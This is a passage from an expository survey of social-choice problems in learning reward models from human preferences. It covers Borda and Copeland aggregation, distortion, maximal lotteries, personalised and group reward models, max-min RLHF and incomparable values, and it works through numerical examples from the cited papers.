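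Take the earlier group of five people, three of whom rank faith above mixed above secular, while two rank mixed above secular above faith.

| Reply | Preferred to faith | Preferred to mixed | Preferred to secular | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Secular | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer the mixed reply to the faith-based one, but 60% actually prefer the faith-based one. Correcting this error would make the model's predictions about the secular reply worse. Policy training can then magnify the mixed reply's small lead in reward. If β, which sets how strongly training favors higher reward, is 10, a lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds of the mixed reply against the faith-based one by more than 20.

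The mixed reply may still be a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last. The Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies with strong but divided support. Critics say this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators, like voters in a Borda count, have an incentive to rank their favourite's closest rival last.

The result also depends on which replies the developer samples. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which some replies are drawn more often than others, and each reply's Borda count is its average win rate against a randomly drawn reply. In the example, the mixed reply gets the highest reward only if the secular reply makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Below that, the faith-based reply does. A model that generates many paraphrases of the secular reply can therefore change which of the other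 two ranks higher, even if people's preferences stay the same.

One remedy gives a reply less weight in the loss when it has many near-duplicates. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that this keeps the rewards stable when someone adds a paraphrase. Their method needs a measure of distance between replies, so the developer still has to decide when two replies count as the same.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems also replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. This looks like data cleaning, but it changes the rule from Borda to *Copeland*, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. The faith-based reply wins two contests and comes first, reversing the outcome under Borda.

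Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of possible scores for each reply, which is wide where people disagree. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which raters had judged which. The method identified replies on which the two goals conflicted. Penalising replies with widely spread scores also made the model much less likely to prefer answers to harmful requests that users had disguised. In the 60/40 example, such a distribution could show that people disagree about A and B, but not that one side cares ten times as much.

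### Which replies the model can tell apart

A real reward model first turns a reply into a list of numbers, called its *features* or *embedding*, and a small final layer turns those into a reward. Two replies with identical features get identical rewards, so the model can't set every reply's reward independently.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the features affect aggregation. They assume that each person has their own utilities and chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. Averaging everyone's choice probabilities gives a pooled probability for each pair of replies. The *excess loss* of a reward model is how much worse it predicts choices than the pooled probabilities would. It splits exactly into two parts:

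excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

Both parts are defined using coarse probabilities, which average the pooled probabilities over all pairs that have the same features. The *embedding loss* is the average KL divergence of the coarse probabilities from the true pooled ones. It measures the loss from treating different replies as the same. The *agreement cost* is the average KL divergence of the reward's predictions from the coarse probabilities. The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for every pair with the same features, so the second part depends only on the average over those pairs.

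Their main example has three replies with the same win rates as the cycle among the three communities, where two-thirds majorities prefer the faith-based reply to the mixed one, the mixed one to the secular one, and the secular one to the faith-based one. Each reply has two features, each 0 or 1, which we can interpret as whether the reply keeps to one outlook and whether it contains secular advice. The faith-based reply is then (1, 0), the mixed one (0, 1) and the secular one (1, 1).

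A model that uses only the outlook feature can't distinguish the faith-based reply from the secular one, so it must predict an even split between them, although two thirds of people prefer the secular reply.

With both features, every reply can have its own reward. A win probability of 2/3 requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Faith would have to lead mixed, mixed lead secular, and secular lead faith, each by log 2, for a total of 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any three numbers, the gaps around the cycle add up to 0, because each number is added once and subtracted once, so no reward can match all three probabilities.

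The best available reward gives all three replies the same score. Its excess loss is about 0.038 per pair (counting pairs that contain the same reply twice, as the formula does), and all of it is agreement cost. With only the outlook feature, the excess loss is also 0.038, but all of it is embedding loss. Adding the second feature therefore replaces embedding loss with agreement cost without changing the total.

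Dong and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. For any three replies, they sum the reward gaps that the coarse probabilities would require around the cycle. The agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of the average square of this sum, with less weight on triples that contain a very one-sided comparison. In the example, the bound is 0.012, about a third of the true agreement cost. Richer features can't increase the embedding loss. They also can't lower the bound, because distinguishing more replies can reveal more cycles.

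The analysis assumes that each richer set of features preserves all the distinctions the smaller set made, and that the two replies in each pair are independent draws. The lower bound also applies only to rewards that never predict a more lopsided split than the coarse probabilities show. The reward fitted to the group of five above violates this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild. The reward predicts that 78% prefer the faith-based reply to the secular one, when the true figure is 60%.

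They then measured both parts of the loss in four settings:

- *Synthetic data*, with several types of annotator whose utilities combine a shared ranking, a cyclic component that varies between types, and noise.
- *Jester*, a collection of people's ratings of jokes, which they converted into comparisons.
- *Sushi*, a collection of people's rankings of types of sushi.
- *MT-Bench*, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies in conversations of several turns.

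For the real datasets, Dong and colleagues took the features from pretrained models that turn sentences into numbers. In all four settings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, both for explicit reward models and for the rewards implicit in DPO. They conclude that the best number of features depends on the dataset.

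However, if a richer set of features preserves every earlier distinction, the final layer can ignore the additions and give the same rewards as before, so the lowest total loss that a reward could reach can't rise. Where the measured total did rise, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete fitting or feature sets that didn't preserve all the earlier distinctions. The DPO tests kept the policy fixed instead of retraining it for each set of features, and averaged its implicit rewards over replies with the same features.

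The split is still useful for diagnosis. If most of the remaining loss is agreement cost from cycles, better features won't remove it, and the developer would need a model that doesn't reduce each reply to one score. Using fewer features would hide the cycles without resolving the disagreement between people.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the features and the reward together would find the best balance. In their version, each round fits the model and then makes high-reward replies more common in the next round's data. This process isn't guaranteed to reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. It can settle only when all the remaining replies have the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. In a test with synthetic data over ten rounds, the total loss rose. Because this result depends on the data changing between rounds, it doesn't show that training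 the features and reward together on a fixed dataset would fail.

A lower loss also doesn't make the aggregation fairer. In the opening example, the reward that favours A predicts the 60/40 split exactly, so both parts of the formula are 0 and there is no excess loss. Mean utility still favours B by 3.4.

### Unanimous preferences and majorities

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since a reply that everyone prefers to another must have the higher count. This guarantee can fail when the reward depends on features. Luise Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for *linear* rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They examined two conditions:

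- *Pareto optimality*: the rewards respect every unanimous preference, as in Arrow's weak Pareto condition.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, the rewards follow that ranking.

For a broad family of training losses, including Bradley-Terry, the best linear reward can violate each condition, even if every person's own preferences are linear in the same features.

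*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a single annotator. Suppose the annotator scores a reply by adding half the value of its first feature to the value of its second. The reward's two weights must form a vector of length 1.

| Reply | Features | Annotator's score | Best reward under the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
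| P | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Q | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| R | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.094 |

The best weights are about 0.998 and 0.055. They rank Q above R, although the only annotator prefers R. P differs greatly from the other two replies, almost entirely in the first feature, so increasing that feature's weight reduces the loss on two of the three comparisons. R and Q are so close together that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

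Without the limit, the model could fit all three comparisons by making both weights larger. Real training may have no explicit limit, but disagreement also limits the weights. If people disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss on the choices of whoever prefers the lower-scoring reply. As a result, larger differences that people disagree about can outweigh a small one that everyone agrees on.

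The problem persists with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. For degree 2, their construction needs only eight replies and three voters. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, under suitable limits on the parameters.

Their positive result assumes that, in the training data, the differences between the features of compared replies all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Under this and some further assumptions, the best linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs outside the training data, but majority consistency can still fail. (Dong and colleagues credit the paper with a reweighted loss that guarantees both conditions, but the guarantee covers only Pareto optimality and comes from the distribution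 of comparisons.) Real replies won't be spread so evenly, so a developer would have to select or reweight comparisons to approximate that distribution.

Pareto optimality may matter more when the voters are principles than when they are people. Hundreds of annotators seldom agree unanimously, but one reply can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, and it would be hard to defend giving the better reply the lower reward.

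Ge and colleagues also found a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, trying replies in order of how many majority contests they win. It accepts a reply only if some linear reward can put it in that position without violating a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a linear reward can represent each person's ranking.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption and measures how far a linear reward falls short. The method lets each reply's reward deviate from the linear formula by an amount called *slack*, then finds the smallest total slack that satisfies both conditions. If the majority preferences contain cycles, it removes enough majority comparisons to break the cycles but keeps every unanimous one.

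For example, suppose three replies have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, which allows two of the six possible rankings. Suppose people want the middle reply first, then the one at 2, then the one at 0. Using a weight of 1 and adding slack of 1.001 to the middle reply gives rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2, which produces this ranking.

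But slack belongs to particular replies, so it can't help with a reply the model hasn't seen. Without slack, the weight of 1 again puts the middle reply second. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the linear part alone gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences called Machine Deliberation, the linear part of their reward had 16.12% fewer violations of the two conditions than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The guarantee covers the listed replies with their slack, but the reward that a developer can use on new replies still has violations.

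Neither condition takes account of how much people care. In the 60/40 example, ranking A first satisfies both.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

*Distortion* measures how much mean utility can be lost by not knowing how strongly people care. It is the highest mean utility any policy could achieve, divided by the mean utility of the policy the rule selects, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. A distortion of 5 means that the best policy could have five times the mean utility of the selected one. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang applied the idea to language models in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

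The analysis assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and are comparable across people. It also assumes Bradley-Terry choices with a common *sharpness* k, meaning that the log-odds of choosing one option over another are k times the difference in their utilities. Suppose k is 10. For 90% of people, A is worth 0.025 and B is worth 0. For the other 10%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. A wins 50.6% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher fitted reward, even though B's mean utility is about 4.4 times as high (0.1 against 0.0225).

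If k is 20 and A is worth only 0.0125 to the majority, the comparison results stay the same but the ratio doubles to 8.9. The more consistently people choose the option they prefer, the smaller a preference can be and still win a vote. Less consistent choices would contain more information about who cares more strongly.

For large k, no rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. Fitting a reward and choosing the reply with the highest score has a worst-case distortion of at least about k, and the best known upper limit grows with k². These results leave out the KL term that keeps a policy close to its starting point. With that term, *Distortion of AI Alignment* finds that RLHF's worst case is exponentially worse than the best method's. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the comparison pairs aren't independent draws from the same distribution.

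Distortion is a worst-case measure, so the results don't show that ordinary training usually loses this much. They also cover only mean utility, so a developer who wanted to maximise the Nash product or protect the worst-off would need a different measure.

Asking each person slightly more can recover some of the missing information. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between two replies, while another population is evenly divided between strong supporters of each. With one answer per person, both populations produce a 50/50 split. If everyone answered the same question twice, about half the indifferent people would change their answer, but almost nobody in the divided population would. Halpern and colleagues report similar results for linear preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of views in a population, so a developer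 can choose any welfare rule. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

### Pairwise models and lotteries

A developer can also replace the single score with a *general preference model*, which takes two replies and returns the probability that a person prefers one to the other. It can represent the cycle of two-thirds majorities exactly, because its three probabilities don't have to come from three rewards. But the developer still has to decide what the assistant should say.

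One rule for this is the *maximal lottery*, which assigns each reply a probability. If we draw one reply from this lottery and another from any other distribution, then on average at least as many people prefer the lottery's reply as prefer the other one. Such a lottery always exists, even when every reply loses to some other reply.

Suppose the first of the three communities makes up 45% of the population, the second 30% and the third 25%. Then 70% prefer faith to mixed, 75% prefer mixed to secular, and 55% prefer secular to faith, so the margins are 40, 50 and 10 percentage points. In a three-way cycle like this one, each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two replies.

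| | Faith | Mixed | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate (Borda) | 57.5% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Probability in the maximal lottery | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The secular reply has the lowest Borda count, but the lottery gives it a 40% chance because it is the only reply that a majority prefers to the faith-based one. The mixed reply's chance drops to 10% because the faith-based reply beats it by a wide margin.

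*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to whole policies. In its game, two policies answer the same prompts, and each scores when the preference model favours its reply. The policy trains against versions of itself and aims for an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. For a single prompt with a fixed list of replies and no KL term, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

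Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, about k/2, which is at most roughly half the worst case for fitting a reward. This guarantee still holds with a KL term when Nash learning is compared with policies that stay equally close to the starting point. Adding exact copies of a reply doesn't affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can, however slight the difference.

These gains don't give minorities more protection. When one reply beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the opening example, it would always choose A, so the 40% who prefer B by 10 units would never get B. In the group of five, it would always choose the faith-based reply, whereas the fitted reward favours the mixed reply, which nobody ranks last.

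The method also has practical drawbacks. Scoring ten replies takes ten evaluations with a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 45. Training against a changing opponent is more complicated than maximising a fixed reward, and there is no longer a score to show how close a losing reply came.

A lottery also doesn't match replies to the people who want them. With the probabilities in the table, a user from the first community would get their last choice, the secular reply, 40% of the time, and a user from the second would get theirs, the faith-based reply, 50% of the time. Giving each of them a suitable reply requires reward models that differ by person or group.

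## Describing a population by several value systems

If a developer fits a separate reward model to each group, someone has to decide who belongs to which group, and that choice can change the result. Suppose three communities, each with five people, vote on a proposal, with 3, 3 and 0 people in favour. If each community casts one vote according to its majority, the proposal passes two to one, even though only 6 of the 15 people support it.

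This is *two-stage aggregation*, which combines people within each community and then combines the communities. Value weights behave similarly. Suppose the six supporters give some value a weight of 0.6 and the other nine people give it 0.1.

| Rule | Result in each community | Result across communities | Result for all 15 people at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
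| Mean (p = 2) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Midpoint of extremes (p = ∞) | 0.35, 0.35, 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.35 |

Of these rules, only the mean gives the same result both ways, and only because the communities are equally large.

If the third community splits into one of three people and one of two, and each community still has one vote, the result is a 2–2 tie, although nobody has changed their mind. Average support across communities also falls from 40% to 30%. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about AI systems that combine several perspectives with equal weight, where splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence. Weighting communities by population brings the average back to 40%. But the proposal would still win a vote of communities weighted this way, because the two that favour it contain 10 of the 15 people.

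An analyst can take boundaries from a map or a census, or look for them in the data, as the deliberation platform Polis does when it finds opinion groups in people's votes.

### Agreements between parties with similar values

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let groups form from the value systems themselves. Their method works as follows:

1. Each party states its value weights, its interpretations, and a tolerance for each, meaning how far from its own position it is willing to go.
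2. Two parties form a link if their weights and their interpretations are both closer together than the smaller of the two parties' tolerances.
3. In each round, every party moves a little towards the parties it has links with, and a little back towards its own original position.
4. Parties that have come close enough form new links, and parties that have moved too far apart lose theirs.
5. The pull back towards the original positions weakens over time, until all the parties in a connected group hold the same value system.

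Under certain technical conditions, this shared value system maximises the group's total utility, measured by the squared gaps described earlier. The method is decentralised because parties share their value systems only with their neighbours in the network, so no central server has to store them all.

A party can end up in an agreement it would reject, even though the tolerances are meant to prevent this. Suppose four parties weight one of two values at 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, and each tolerates a gap of up to 0.11. Each party links only to its nearest neighbours, but these links join all four into one group, which settles on 0.5. The two outermost parties end up 0.15 from where they started. This can happen because the method compares the parties' current positions with each other and doesn't check how far each party has moved.

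Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. They gave everyone the same tolerances, based on the distances between pairs of participants, rather than asking each person for their own. With tolerances at the lower quartile of these distances, the participants formed 45 groups. This fell to 8 groups at the median, 3 at the upper quartile and 1 at the maximum. For 36 European countries, the lower quartile gave 11 groups, the median 2 and the upper quartile 1.

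The groups can differ sharply. With the Dutch data divided into eight groups, one group ranked becoming a national energy supplier first and another ranked it last. With the European data divided into two, one group's agreement contains negative judgments of parenthood by same-sex couples under both religiosity and permissiveness (−0.62 and −0.38), while the other's contains positive ones (0.11 and 0.32). The single European consensus at p = 2 had a verdict of −0.13, a position neither group holds.

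The researchers report that several agreements give individuals much better utilities than the single consensus produced by ℓp-regression. Some of this improvement is guaranteed, because with 876 groups every participant would have a perfect fit. A comparison with ordinary clustering into the same number of groups would show how much the method itself contributes.

The number of groups also affects any later step that combines them. At the smallest tolerance, the Dutch data produced one large group and many much smaller ones, often with a single member. If all 45 groups had an equal say in the municipality's energy policy, one resident could have as much influence as the entire largest group.

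### Shared interpretations with several sets of weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from people's choices instead of their stated value systems. They describe a society by one shared set of interpretations, several sets of value weights, and an assignment of each person to one of those sets. They use two measures to judge the description:

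- *Representativeness* is the share of a person's choices that their group's value system predicts, averaged over everyone.
- *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which two groups' value systems disagree, taking the two most similar groups.

Adding groups tends to raise representativeness but lowers conciseness if the new groups resemble the old ones. The researchers therefore look for the description with the highest ratio of conciseness to the share of choices it fails to predict.

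The algorithm repeatedly assigns each person to the value system that best predicts their choices, then adjusts the weights and interpretations to fit the new groups. Because these steps can get stuck on a poor solution, it also makes random changes, such as adding or removing a group.

The weights and interpretations have to be learned together, because people's judgements under a single value determine only the order of the options. For example, suppose train X is the fastest of three, Y is the cheapest, and Z is in between on both. On speed, X scores 1, Z 0.3 and Y 0. On cost, Y scores 1, X scores 0, and Z could score 0.3 or 0.7 without changing the order. A traveller prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If Z scores 0.3 on cost, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for cost give totals of 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.3 for Z, which match the traveller's ranking. If Z scores 0.7, no weights work, because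 preferring X to Y requires a larger weight on speed, while preferring Y to Z requires a larger weight on cost.

The researchers applied the method to 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the travellers chose based on time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval, and used the model to determine which route was more comfortable when these two criteria conflicted.

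With one value system, representativeness was 80.7%, and nearly all the weight went to comfort. This may be partly because the model could adjust the interpretation of comfort more freely than that of any other value. Two value systems had the best ratio but raised representativeness only to 81.5%, so the researchers preferred three, which reached 84.5%. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Travellers in group | Weight of time | Weight of cost | Weight of comfort | Choices predicted | On business trips | On shopping trips |
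|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| All 388 | – | – | – | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

Business travellers are concentrated in the group that cares about time and shoppers in the group that cares about cost, which is encouraging because the algorithm was not given the purpose of anyone's trip. But the gain from using three value systems is small, about one more correct prediction for every three travellers, and some gain was certain once each traveller could have the best-fitting of the three. The algorithm also always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, up to 12, so it didn't determine the number of groups on its own.

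A further test raises doubts about whether the travellers form three groups. The researchers fitted one unrestricted reward model to everyone's choices, without values or groups, and it predicted 96.4% of them. They still prefer their own method because the model's scores did not correspond to time efficiency, cost efficiency or comfort. But if one reward can account for nearly all the choices, much of the apparent disagreement may come from requiring each value system to be a weighted sum of three simple values. The model might also have overfitted to the particular pairs of routes, since each traveller compared different ones. Testing it on new choices would help to distinguish these explanations.

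*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to sequences of actions and also learns a policy for each group. The tests used simulated agents, so the researchers knew the true value systems. In a firefighting task, 15 agents held five value systems that differed in how they weighted professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The method found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. Its average representativeness was 96.8%, compared with 91.5% for the earlier method. In a driving task with values of achievement, safety and comfort, 28 agents held 14 value systems. The method found only four to six groups but still reached 90.8%, compared with 77.1% for the earlier method.

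The driving result shows that a description can predict people's choices well even when its number of value systems is far from the true number. The simulated agents fit the method's assumptions because they share interpretations and have fixed weights. The tests therefore show how well the method recovers this structure when it exists, but they can't show whether real societies have it.

### Reward models that vary from person to person

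Another approach leaves out group boundaries and gives each person their own reward function, built from parts that everyone shares. In the simplest version, person i's reward for a reply y is

r_i(y) = w_i1 φ_1(y) + w_i2 φ_2(y) + … + w_iK φ_K(y)

The model learns the functions φ, called the *basis*, from everyone's comparisons, while each person has their own K weights. Such models are called *low-rank* because a few basis functions account for the rewards of a large population. A value system with shared interpretations has the same form, with one named value for each basis function.

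The shared basis makes it possible to learn each person's weights from a few comparisons. Suppose there are two basis functions, one for religious content and one for secular content, and each person's two weights sum to one. A person's choice between a faith-based reply and a secular one shows whether their weight on religious content is above or below 0.5. Other pairs of replies test other thresholds. If the person always chose consistently, five well-designed comparisons would locate the weight within a range of width 1/32. Real choices are noisy, so the model would need more. If someone cares about something the basis doesn't cover, no number of comparisons will make the model represent them correctly.

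*PAL* (Chen et al., 2024) gives each person an *ideal point* in a space of possible replies. The closer a reply is to that point, the more the person likes it. The model learns a few shared prototypes and places each person at a weighted mix of them, so it can generalise to new users from a few examples. Chen and colleagues report accuracy competitive with strong baselines on preferences between summaries, between generated images, and on a partly synthetic dataset of personas.

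The ranking also depends on how the model compares replies with the user's ideal point. Suppose the faith-based reply is at (1, 0), the secular one at (0, 1) and the mixed one at (0.5, 0.5), and a user's ideal point is (0.6, 0.4). A model based on distance ranks the mixed reply first because it is closest. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which compares several personalised methods, describes a version of PAL that instead multiplies each coordinate of the reply by the matching coordinate of the ideal point and adds the results. This gives the faith-based reply 0.6, the mixed reply 0.5 and the secular reply 0.4, so the faith-based reply comes first. With these fixed positions, the second formula can never make the mixed reply anyone's single favourite. A trained model could avoid this by moving the mixed reply.

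*Latent-variable* models, such as variational preference learning (VPL), are more flexible. A network uses a person's earlier comparisons to estimate a short list of numbers, the latent vector, which the reward model takes as an additional input. After one or two comparisons, many vectors are still plausible, so predictions stay close to those for people in general. They become more personal as the number of comparisons grows.

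The weights in these models don't have a fixed meaning, because different bases can produce the same rewards. If an analyst aggregates the weights directly, the result can therefore depend on the basis. Suppose three people have weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the third is indifferent to everything. The median of each weight is 0, and the group appears indifferent. If the analyst instead uses the sum and the difference of the two basis functions as the basis, the same people have weights of (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0), with medians of 0.5 and 0. These medians convert to (0.5, 0.5) in the original basis, so the group now appears to value both kinds of content. Taking the mean gives the same group rewards in both bases.

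For similar reasons, Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a component as a real community or value just because it predicts choices well. They recommend checking whether the component stays the same when the model is fitted to a different sample, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything to simple descriptors such as age. If researchers give it a name, such as "traditional", they should check with people that the name fits.

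### Matching the share of people who hold each judgement

Some models describe disagreement without tracking who made each choice. One is distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of possible scores for each reply. Another is an *ensemble*, a weighted collection of reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes that ensembles be *pairwise calibrated*. For example, if 60% of people prefer one reply to another, reward functions with 60% of the total weight should score that reply higher.

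An ensemble can represent the cycle that a single reward function cannot. With one equally weighted reward function for each of the three communities, it reproduces all three two-thirds majorities.

Including every annotator's true reward function would give perfect calibration, but nobody observes those functions, and the ensemble would be as large as the population. The paper proves that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard in general, but that a small, approximately calibrated one always exists. Its existence is easy to show if the error is the average squared gap between the ensemble's shares and the true ones. Suppose we pick k people at random and use their reward functions as the ensemble. If a share p of the population prefers one reply to another, the share in the ensemble has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the expected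 error is at most 0.01, or a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

Matching every share still leaves important facts undetermined. Consider two populations choosing between replies A, B and C.

- In the first, half the people rank A above B above C, and the other half rank C above B above A.
- In the second, half rank B above A above C, and the other half rank C above A above B.

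In both populations, every pair of replies splits people 50/50, so the same ensemble is perfectly calibrated for both. But the reply that nobody ranks last is B in the first population and A in the second. A developer looking for a safe compromise would need to know which of the two populations they had.

Two comparisons from the same person can distinguish the two populations, but one comparison per person can't, however many people take part. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. In the second, everyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. Which comparisons came from the same person is therefore worth recording, even if the developer never uses that person's identity for anything else.

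Shares for the whole population can also conceal errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of people in one and 20% in the other choose some option. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the correct overall share of 50%.

### Choosing a shared outcome

A developer with a perfect description of the disagreement still has to decide what the assistant should do. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a separate reward model for each group, but argues that having these models isn't enough when the goal is one language model that serves everybody.

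Suppose the three communities are equally large and their scores for the faith-based, mixed and secular replies are comparable. As before, the first community scores the replies 10, 6 and 0, the second scores them 0, 10 and 2, and the third scores them 9, 0 and 10. The table compares four ways of using this information and leaves out the KL term.

| Rule | Chance of faith, mixed and secular replies | First community's average score | Second community's | Third community's |
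|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Max-min over groups | 24%, 46%, 30% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Sampling in proportion | 33%, 33%, 33% | 5.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| User choice | Each user's favourite | 10 | 10 | 10 |

**Max-min over groups.** MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy to make the lowest average reward of any group as high as possible. When the assistant could give only one reply, maximin ranked all replies equally because each left some community with 0. A policy can vary its replies, and here it can give every community an average of 5.2.

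*MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training amounts to ordinary training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, using whichever weights make the best achievable sum as low as possible. In the example, these weights are about 0.13, 0.44 and 0.43. They give every reply the same weighted score of 5.2, so no policy can score higher. The second and third communities get most of the weight because they are harder to satisfy together with the others.

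The main objection to max-min training is that, like maximin, it needs utility levels that can be compared across communities, and comparisons between replies don't provide them. Adding 5 to all of the second community's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but raises the chance of the faith-based reply from 24% to 62% and lowers the chance of the mixed reply, that community's favourite, from 46% to 20%.

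The result also depends on how the groups are drawn. Suppose an analyst identifies a fourth group that scores the faith-based reply 1 and the others 0. However small this group is, on the original scores the assistant would give the faith-based reply 91% of the time, and the second community's average score would fall to 0.9. Treating groups equally can therefore make most people much worse off for a very small benefit to a few.

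**Sampling in proportion.** The assistant can instead pick a group at random, with probability proportional to its size, and give that group's favourite reply. This doesn't require comparing utilities between groups. Splitting a group makes no difference if both parts have the same favourite, and nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite. The proportions must come from a real count of people, because the weights of components in a latent model may not match population shares.

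But like the maximal lottery, a random draw often gives people a reply that suits another community. If the communities make up 45%, 30% and 25% of users, a user gets their own community's favourite only 35.5% of the time on average, while always giving the faith-based reply would give 45% of users their favourite. Sampling also gives every view its share of replies, including views that most people consider dangerous, unless someone decides which ones to exclude.

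**User choice.** The assistant can let users pick a value system, or infer one from their earlier choices. This is clearly the best option for the grieving user, since the reply mostly affects that user and each community can get its favourite. But the developer still has to decide which value systems to offer, and none of them may fit a user from a group that the model leaves out.

The main objection is that many decisions affect people who didn't choose them. If Súdwest-Fryslân builds large-scale energy generation in a few places because some residents want it, their neighbours have to live with it too. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, particularly where most residents belong to one group. But people with similar values don't always live in the same place, and where the groups are mixed, the municipality still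 needs a rule for choosing one policy.

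## Incomparable and protected values: when one number is not enough

One resident of Súdwest-Fryslân may be unable to say whether cheaper energy would make up for turbines across a familiar landscape. Their ranking has a gap, and giving each option a single score would fill that gap with a preference they don't have. Another resident may insist that no saving could make up for the turbines. They can rank the options easily, but no value weight can express their refusal to trade the landscape for savings.

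### Incomparability, indifference and ignorance

Two options are *incomparable* for someone if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom.

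A small bonus can show that such a person isn't merely indifferent. Suppose the move came with an extra €100 a year. Someone who thought the two countries equally good would now prefer to move, because any advantage breaks a tie. Someone who still can't rank them never thought them equal. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out roughly as follows:

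1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

Someone who believes that one country would suit them better, but doesn't know which, won't be swayed by €100 either, so the bonus doesn't rule out ignorance. The argument needs premise 1 to be true, and ignorance leaves open whether it is. Some philosophers think it is never true, and that with enough knowledge we could rank everything. A developer can partly test this by giving people more information, which should reduce their ignorance but not any real incomparability.

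### Parity and vagueness

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks that many such options can still be compared. She proposes a fourth relation, being *on a par*, in addition to better, worse and equally good. One of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. *Parity and comparability* objects that this principle may beg the question, since someone who believes in incomparability has little reason to grant it.

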